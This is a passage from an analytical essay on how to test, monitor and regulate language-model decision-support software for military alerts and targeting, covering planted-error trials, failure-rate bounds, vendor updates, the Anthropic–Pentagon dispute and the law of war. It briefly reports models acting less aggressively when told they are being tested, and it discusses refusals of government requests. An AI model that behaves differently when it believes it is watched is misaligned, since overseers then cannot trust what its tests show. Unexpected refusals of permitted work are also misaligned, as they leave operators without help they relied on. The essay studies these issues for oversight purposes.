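Suppose 60 qualified watch officers each handle 60 simulated alerts over several days. Each officer handles 20 with their existing tools, 20 with the new search results but no recommendation, and 20 with the full system, which gives 1,200 decisions per condition. Each alert appears equally often under each condition, and the officers meet the conditions in different orders. Testers include the search-only condition because much of the benefit may come from finding documents faster, which doesn't require a language model's advice. They also run the model alone on the same alerts and score its top recommendation as if somebody had carried it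 out.

Most of the test alerts should be harmless, as most alerts at sea are. Before the test, a panel of experienced officers agrees on the acceptable responses to each alert. If the panel can't agree on an alert, it doesn't count toward the accuracy score. Judges then mark the tested officers' decisions without knowing which tools each officer had. The published accounts of the Air Force's DASH experiments don't mention this precaution.

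Two of the 20 alerts in each condition are ones for which the full system gives wrong advice. The most realistic wrong advice is the model's own, saved from earlier runs without an officer. Testers can plant other errors to cover known weaknesses:

| Planted error | What a careful officer could find |
|---|---|
| The recommendation cites a cargo flight that the airline has cancelled | The cancellation notice among the search results |
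| The text describes a climbing aircraft as descending | The live radar record |
| Two "independent" reports come from one source | The same origin in both provenance records |
| The recommendation relies on yesterday's rules of engagement | The date on the standing orders |
| The software says nothing about a second aircraft | The second track on her radar |

The last row tests for errors of omission, which the aircraft-identification experiments couldn't measure. Some of the planted errors should push towards force and others towards doing nothing, so testers can see whether officers are better at resisting one kind.

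Half of the alerts allow eight minutes and half allow two. Some arrive three at a time, and in some the data link fails. The testers record:

- the share of acceptable decisions, separately for right and wrong advice;
- serious mistakes, such as firing on an airliner or failing to respond to an attack;
- the time to the first useful action, such as a radio call;
- which evidence the officer opened before deciding.

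They should also set the pass mark in advance, because almost any result will look acceptable on one of these measures.

Suppose the test produces these shares of acceptable decisions (the numbers are invented):

| | Alerts where the model is right | Alerts where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with existing tools | 80% | 70% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% |
| Officer with the full system | 95% | 40% |

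The test contains more wrong advice than the officers would normally meet, so the testers have to reweight the results. Let e be the model's error rate, which they can measure cheaply on thousands of alerts without an officer. The overall share of acceptable decisions with the full system is

(1 − e) × 95% + e × 40%.

If e is 10 per cent, officers with the full system make acceptable decisions 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for officers with their existing tools and 90 per cent for the model alone. The team narrowly fails DIU's standard because it doesn't beat the model. But the officers correct 40 per cent of the model's mistakes, while making unacceptable decisions in 5 per cent of the cases where its advice is good. That trade-off is worth accepting if some of the corrected mistakes involve airliners.

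The software stops helping when e reaches one in three, where 95 − 55e equals 80 − 10e. An armed force should know this threshold before a war starts, because the model's error rate may rise quickly during one.

The 40 per cent figure comes from 120 wrong-advice decisions, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points, or somewhat more because each officer made two of the decisions. That is precise enough to detect a large effect on judgement, but the test is far too small to rule out rare disasters.

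### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and the basis of the rule of thumb used in earlier sections. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to get the bound below one in 1,000. If one failure occurs, they need about 4,700 trials for the same bound, and if two occur, about 6,300.

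A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand what they will do after a single failure, or they will be tempted to explain it away.

The trials must also be independent. A vendor could take 100 scenarios, reword each one 30 times and report 3,000 trials. If the results within each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those trials are worth only about 190 independent ones:

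3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

The bound is then roughly 1.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

In trials with people, 3,000 alerts at eight and a half minutes each take 425 hours of officers' time, not counting the time of the staff who run the simulator. An armed force could spare that much time to test a warship's main warning system, but could hardly do so for every small tool that a headquarters builds.

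Even a perfect test record is evidence only about alerts like those in the test. Suppose the system fails on 0.1 per cent of such alerts. Suppose also that in the first week of a war, one alert in ten is of a kind the testers never included, such as a drone broadcasting an airliner's identity, and the system fails on a fifth of those. The overall failure rate is then about 2.1 per cent (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%), 21 times the rate for alerts like those tested. CSET warns that combat data are scarce, so testers can't simply collect the missing cases.

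The enemy also chooses which cases arise. A weakness that affects one alert in 1,000 when alerts arrive by chance could affect every alert in an attack, if the enemy finds it and repeats it. The 3/n rule assumes random sampling, which an enemy has no reason to follow. Testers therefore need a separate team that deliberately looks for weaknesses, although if the team finds none, it is much harder to quantify what that result shows.

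### A safety case for one stated use

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British defence standards have long called for safety cases for military equipment.

The main claim for the frigate's software might be: "On peacetime patrol, watch officers who use this software on unidentified-aircraft alerts make no more serious mistakes than officers without it." The argument for it could rest on five supporting claims:

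| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews use the software only for this task | Locked settings and usage logs | Logs showing that crews use it to choose targets |
| Officers make no more serious mistakes with it | The test with 60 officers | More mistakes than the limit set in advance |
| It can't propose firing or send an order | Inspection of the code and attempts to break it | A tester getting a forbidden response onto the screen |
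| Crews notice when it stops working | Drills with the model switched off | A crew treating a blank panel as an all-clear |
| Somebody will withdraw it when conditions change | A named officer with authority, and monitoring | New kinds of alert going unreported for weeks |

The third claim partly makes up for a weakness in the second. Even if none of the 1,200 full-system decisions contains a serious mistake, the test can only show that the rate of such mistakes is below 0.25 per cent. But if the software can't propose firing, its worst errors will usually lead to something an officer can reverse. She could still read a misleading description and decide to fire on her own.

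A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses to look for danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The right-hand column of the table partly protects against this. An independent team, not chosen by the vendor, should try to bring about each event listed there.

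### When the vendor changes the model

A test result applies only to the version of the model, the instructions and the document store that were tested. Kane and Chaudhry argue that frequent changes make "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. The number of AI vendors cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its capacity for evaluation to match.

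An average score doesn't show which errors an update fixed and which it introduced. Suppose the old model gave wrong advice on 90 of 3,000 saved alerts, and the new one does so on 60. If only 20 of the errors are the same, the new model has corrected 70 errors and introduced 40. Officers who have learned the old model's weaknesses won't know to expect those 40.

The amount of retesting can depend on the size of the change. After a small change to the instructions or the document store, software can rerun all the saved alerts overnight. A new version of the same model also needs a smaller test with officers, focused on the alerts on which its advice has changed. A different company's model needs the full test. The ship keeps its current version until the results are in, so the contract must prevent the vendor from updating or withdrawing that version without notice.

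Some of the saved alerts have to stay hidden from the vendor, or developers will gradually tune the model to pass the test. The alerts should also look like ordinary messages, since Chupilkin found that models were less likely to start a war when told in the prompt that they were being tested.

### Monitoring after fielding

Monitors can use the decision log described in the previous section to compare recommendations with outcomes, and to check how often officers refuse advice and whether they were right to. Suppose the tested error rate was 3 per cent. Monitors would then expect six errors in 200 recommendations. Twelve or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so 12 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. But if the error rate has doubled, a batch of 200 will reach that trigger only a little more than half the time, so slow deterioration could easily go unnoticed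 for several batches.

Information about outcomes is also incomplete. The frigate's officer learns within minutes that the aircraft was a cargo flight, but after a strike, people may never find out what was in the building. Monitors should therefore have people fully check a random sample of recommendations, including ones that no one complained about.

CSET recommends regular recertification of units that use such systems, examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, and an officer in each unit who records faults and user mistakes, as units already do for accidents.

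It isn't clear that anyone monitors the fielded systems this closely. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior official said that, because of the urgency, monitoring of the models' effects on users "maybe" hadn't been put in place. An official at Anthropic said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. The model's developers, who are best placed to recognise its faults, therefore could not check for them in military use.

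### Guidance and staff at the military test bodies

Written American guidance covers much of this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The department's guidebook for testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), includes human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" among the areas to test. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced 33 additional tools for generative AI, which includes language models, and a guide that helps project leaders decide whether they need generative AI.

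CDAO has also tried red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for faults. In a pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, participants examined three language models in two medical uses, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that they found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. These findings are useful for identifying faults to fix, but they don't provide a failure rate, and a medical exercise can't show how officers respond to alerts.

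Staffing is a bigger problem. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees tests of whether new systems work in realistic conditions. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of equipment, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

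Sources differ on the size of the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards. The team-by-team table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, adds up to 89 before the order. It shows 30 in June 2025 and a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some were cancelled or merged.

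Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new equipment in February 2026. Software that reaches units by such a route may never have had an independent operational test.

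Outsiders can also see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official justified the removal by saying adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for some details, but the law requires an unclassified version, and without one the public can't tell whether a system passed its tests or was never tested.

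CDAO is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. These figures come from Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises another GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The audit counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the division's working council a formal charter.

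In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for AI systems to perform within acceptable limits, and for those limits to be regularly reviewed and tested, particularly when a system changes or moves to a new setting. The ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), gives project teams duties throughout a system's life. These requirements are close to the retesting described above, but they leave each team to decide how well officers and software must perform together.

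### Fielding quickly and learning in use

Delay also causes harm. In the invented example, officers made unacceptable decisions on 21 per cent of alerts with their existing tools and 10.5 per cent with the full system. On a ship that handles 100 alerts a month, officers would make about ten more bad decisions for every month they waited for the system. Real users also find faults that no tester imagined. CDAO's (2024) summary of a generative AI task force recommended rapid pilots, with test teams embedded in them, to discover the most useful applications. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the lack of evaluation but agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

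But learning from a system in use requires somebody to record the lessons. GAO found that the Defense Department and other agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon allowed for its contracts with AI companies. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators stop using systems when nobody has worked out how they fail.

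As a middle course, the software could run on real ships with its recommendations hidden from the officers. Thirty ships with 100 alerts each would produce 3,000 real cases in a month, at no risk to any aircraft. Nearly all would be false alarms, so they would show little about how the model handles attacks, and the trial would test the model without the officer. It would still expose invented flights, missed notices and bad data before anyone relied on the recommendations.

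The case for speed is convincing where mistakes do little harm and people notice them quickly, as with a summary of the past day's messages, but it is weak for target lists. The outdated entry for the school at Minab stayed in the database for years, and ordinary use didn't correct it before the missile struck.

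## Military rules, the law of war and responsibility

Most of the checks, limits and tests described so far are optional for an armed force. Its obligations come from its own department's policy, national statutes and the law of war. The people who wrote those rules mostly had weapons or soldiers in mind, so it takes some work to determine what the rules require of software that only gives advice.

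### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not clearing up ambiguities from the 2012 version, including in the wording on human judgment.

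Three senior officials have to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as a ship's supervised defences against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the approvals in an emergency. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon also needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and a display they can readily understand.

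Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. The text mostly supports this, since it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them, as long as the operator decides which to attack. So the directive can cover decision-support software if it is part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus the equipment, people and services needed to make them self-sufficient.

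The directive would probably cover a language model built into the combat system of the frigate in the running example, where it points out tracks to the missile operator. It probably would not cover the same model if it ran on a separate computer and wrote only to a screen. Maven is probably outside the directive too, because the missiles can work without it. Keeping the model away from the weapon controls is a sensible safeguard, but it may also exempt the model from the directive's testing and training rules. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so a tool that recommends responses to network intrusions is excluded in any case.

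A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. It requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and teams to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Directive 3000.09 sets no comparable rule for analysts who use a model to write target recommendations.

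### Whether the Pentagon has revised it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No update appears to have been published by late November, but the Pentagon may have issued one without making it public. A 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should hear of any unpublished version.

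The memorandum doesn't tell the secretary to bring decision-support systems under the directive, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to do so. Among other things, they want operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and they want legal reviews of the software. American doctrine divides the cycle into six stages, so if each operator review took ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day would take 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. That much work may be justified for strikes on buildings, but if a force required operator reviews without enough people to do them, its operators would probably approve targets without properly reviewing them.

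Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". The definitions may soon matter more. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and a new chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about future systems.

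### The January 2026 strategy and the defence acts

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is mostly about speed. It set the 30-day deadline for new models and created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in a statute. A safeguard is therefore much more secure if Congress has written it into law. The strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The department then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

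Congress has written few that apply to advice. Its main vehicle is the annual defence authorisation act:

- **Fiscal 2025.** Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Another section requires regular reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Fiscal 2026.** Section 1533 sets up a team to assess AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime.
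- **Fiscal 2027.** The act was not final in October. Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Senate committee's version would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes as a Senate-only provision.

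The nuclear provision is a statement of policy about carrying out the president's decision, not about the advice the president receives beforehand, so it would not clearly cover a language model that summarised a missile warning like the false one of 1979. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither that statement nor the review is a law.

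The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Under the bill, an officer who approved a bad recommendation after ten seconds would still have given the required authorisation.

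### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and issued the formal determination on 3 March 2026.

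He made the designation under two statutes, and the courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She also blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

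On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the department reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused some requests from government users. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company openly building restrictions into its product.

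The majority had less factual support than the quotation suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it.

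On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive branch since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

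Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have protected the people at risk from a bad recommendation. A force could use Claude to draft a thousand target nominations, have an officer approve each in seconds, and still comply with both restrictions. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its model, so its only strong means of enforcement was to train the model to refuse. The court treated that as grounds for the designation.

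The judges have some reason to worry about refusals. If a model refuses a request while a missile is approaching, the watch officer loses help when she most needs it, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But a refusal that the company has disclosed and the navy has tested is much less dangerous than an unexpected one, so this worry supports testing refusals beforehand at least as strongly as it supports forbidding them.

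NSPM-11 now orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is partly a safety rule, since an unannounced update could invalidate months of testing. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as aimed at companies that wish to limit government use. The text doesn't mention usage terms, but after the Anthropic dispute few vendors will want to risk a contract by setting them. A force that dislikes one vendor's terms can also switch to another, so a restriction that has to last belongs in a statute or in the force's own software.

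### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international text that deals most closely with automation bias. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for training the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives states no method for checking whether the training works.

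The REAIM summits, a series of government conferences on responsible military AI, have also produced only voluntary texts. The text agreed in Seoul in 2024 calls for human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, but the United States and China did not.

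The UN talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, but the draft text would also have required a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. American and Russian diplomats removed that requirement in early September 2026, along with one for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays The Washington Post. The talks work by consensus, so either country could block a text it disliked. States were due to meet again in November to discuss whether to give the talks a formal mandate.

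| Instrument | Does it reach decision support? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, whenever forces use the advice in an attack | Yes, on states and individuals |
| US defence acts | Barely; the nuclear policy covers execution | Yes as statutes, but the nuclear section only states a policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | On the US military, until the department changes or waives it |
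| NSPM-11 | Yes | On US agencies; outsiders can't enforce it |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions of December 2024 | One covers military AI generally, the other autonomous weapons | No |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Hardly, since the deletion | No, it is a draft |
| UK directive JSP 936 | Yes | On the Ministry of Defence, as internal policy |
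| NATO's principles of responsible use | Yes | No, they are political commitments |

British policy accepts AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's six principles for AI include accountability and traceability. Both the policy and the principles cover a wider range of software than Directive 3000.09 does, but neither specifies how thoroughly people must check a recommendation.

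### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war applies whatever software a military uses. Its main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they are parties to the treaty.

Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution, under Article 57, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target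 is civilian.

An unsupported claim can distort the proportionality judgement as well as the choice of target. Suppose a model writes, without citing evidence, that the building next to an ammunition depot is empty. If there is a 10 per cent chance that 150 people are sheltering there and the blast would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 15, not zero. The law prescribes no such formula, and a commander also has to consider the worst case, but she can't weigh the risk to those people if she relies on the model's claim that the building is empty.

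These rules apply in armed conflict. On a peacetime patrol, the frigate's officer would have to justify a shot as self-defence, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Boarding the Chinese ship would also have raised questions about the law of the sea before any about targeting.

### Relying on an unsupported recommendation

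Suppose that in wartime the software recommends striking a warehouse tomorrow because "it stores attack drones", and gives no source. An analyst might take ten minutes to find the report behind that claim and look at a recent picture. When Britain joined the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If nobody makes these checks and the commander orders the strike, she has very probably failed to take feasible precautions.

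That remains true even if the warehouse turns out to be full of drones, because the duty concerns what she did before the strike. If her staff checked the source, the picture and the no-strike list, but a family moved in unseen during the night, she may have complied even though the family died.

The duty is to do everything feasible, and a further check can be feasible even if the software is right 98 times out of 100. That record is still relevant evidence of whether relying on the software is reasonable. Suppose a ten-minute check would cut wrong targets from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Over 1,000 targets, it would prevent 15 wrong strikes and take 167 hours of work. A headquarters with a week to prepare would struggle to argue that this was infeasible.

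A crew with one minute to respond to what looks like an incoming missile can't check the sources the software cites, and waiting may kill them. Relying on the software can then be lawful if they have grounds to trust it for this kind of object and see nothing that contradicts it. The feasible precautions had to come earlier, from the people who wrote the software's definitions, loaded the identification codes and trained the crew. The law is less clear about how far Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to those people.

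The hardest case is a commander who is short of time because her own side chose the pace. An overwhelming first day of strikes can have military value, and the definition of "feasible" allows military considerations. But that is a much better argument for quickly striking a missile launcher that may drive away than a building, which can't move. If CNN's sources are right that commanders set aside warnings about old target data before the strike on the school at Minab, a check was available and somebody chose speed over it. Under the Protocol, forces in doubt must also presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not being used for military ones. The database entry described a military site, so the legal question may be whether a warning that the entry was years out of date created enough doubt to require that presumption. I think it should have, at least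 for a fixed target, although a court would want to know exactly what the warning contained and who read it.

A citation doesn't settle the legal question either. Because it makes checking quicker and therefore more feasible, a commander who ignores a working link may be in a worse legal position than one who never had it. Leaving the links out isn't necessarily safer for a force, because that choice is open to question if it could readily have bought software that provides sources.

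### Who answers for the error

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they act on a vendor's mistake. It is still responsible if one office had the correct information and another gave the order, as apparently happened at Minab. Lawyers may dispute, however, whether having information spread across offices counts as a failure to take precautions. States often pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

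Convicting a person is much harder because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some courts and lawyers would include recklessness, but an honest mistake isn't enough. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, American investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative discipline, and nobody faced criminal charges. Military law can also punish negligence as dereliction of duty, which fits an analyst who releases a decisive claim without opening its source, or a commander who ignores a warning on her screen.

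Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If a model invents a fact and everyone honestly believes it, the doctrine may not apply, because there may be no crime by a subordinate. The commander is still responsible in the ordinary military sense, and for her own decisions.

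Vendors are the best protected from liability in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case under an exception for claims that arise from combat. The Pentagon could still hold a vendor to its contract, so the contract should require tested error rates, disclosure of known faults and cooperation with investigators.

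Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal to name one accountable person per engagement would stop responsibility from dissolving among dozens of staff. It could also produce a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. It would be fairer to follow the error to whoever could have caught it:

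- the vendor, if its checker passed a citation to a document that doesn't exist;
- the analyst, if she had time to open the source and didn't;
- the commander, if she saw the gap and went ahead, or set a pace that left no time to look;
- the state, if it never connected the database that held the correction.

Several of these can be true of one strike. NSPM-11 doesn't resolve the question, because its clause on commanders' accountability refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't mention mistaken targets.

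### Whether existing law is enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of armed conflict, holds that people must make the legal judgements about attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019, updated 2021), it accepts that decision-support software could help commanders comply with the law by giving them better information about civilians. It is concerned that people will rely too much on the software and that the speed of decisions will leave no room for judgement. It wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, while for decision support it emphasises designing and using the software so that people can still make the judgements the law requires.

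The United States has long argued that existing law is enough. Its Law of War Manual says that the rules on attacks place obligations on people, not on weapons, so a commander who uses new software has the same duties as before. New rules written for today's models could soon be out of date and discourage tools that reduce civilian deaths.

The two positions differ less on decision support than they appear to, because both leave the duty with a person. I think the American position is right about the duty but assumes too much compliance. The requirement to do "everything feasible" already includes opening the source of a decisive claim. But it doesn't set a minimum review time for watch officers, set an acceptable error rate for buyers or require a log for investigators, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't do so for most of this software either. An armed force could write these details into its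 own orders without waiting for a treaty.

Outsiders also can't easily see whether the existing duty is enforced. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation of Minab, so they can't tell whether investigators treated the missed checks as a breach of the law, a database fault or a failure for which no one in particular was responsible.
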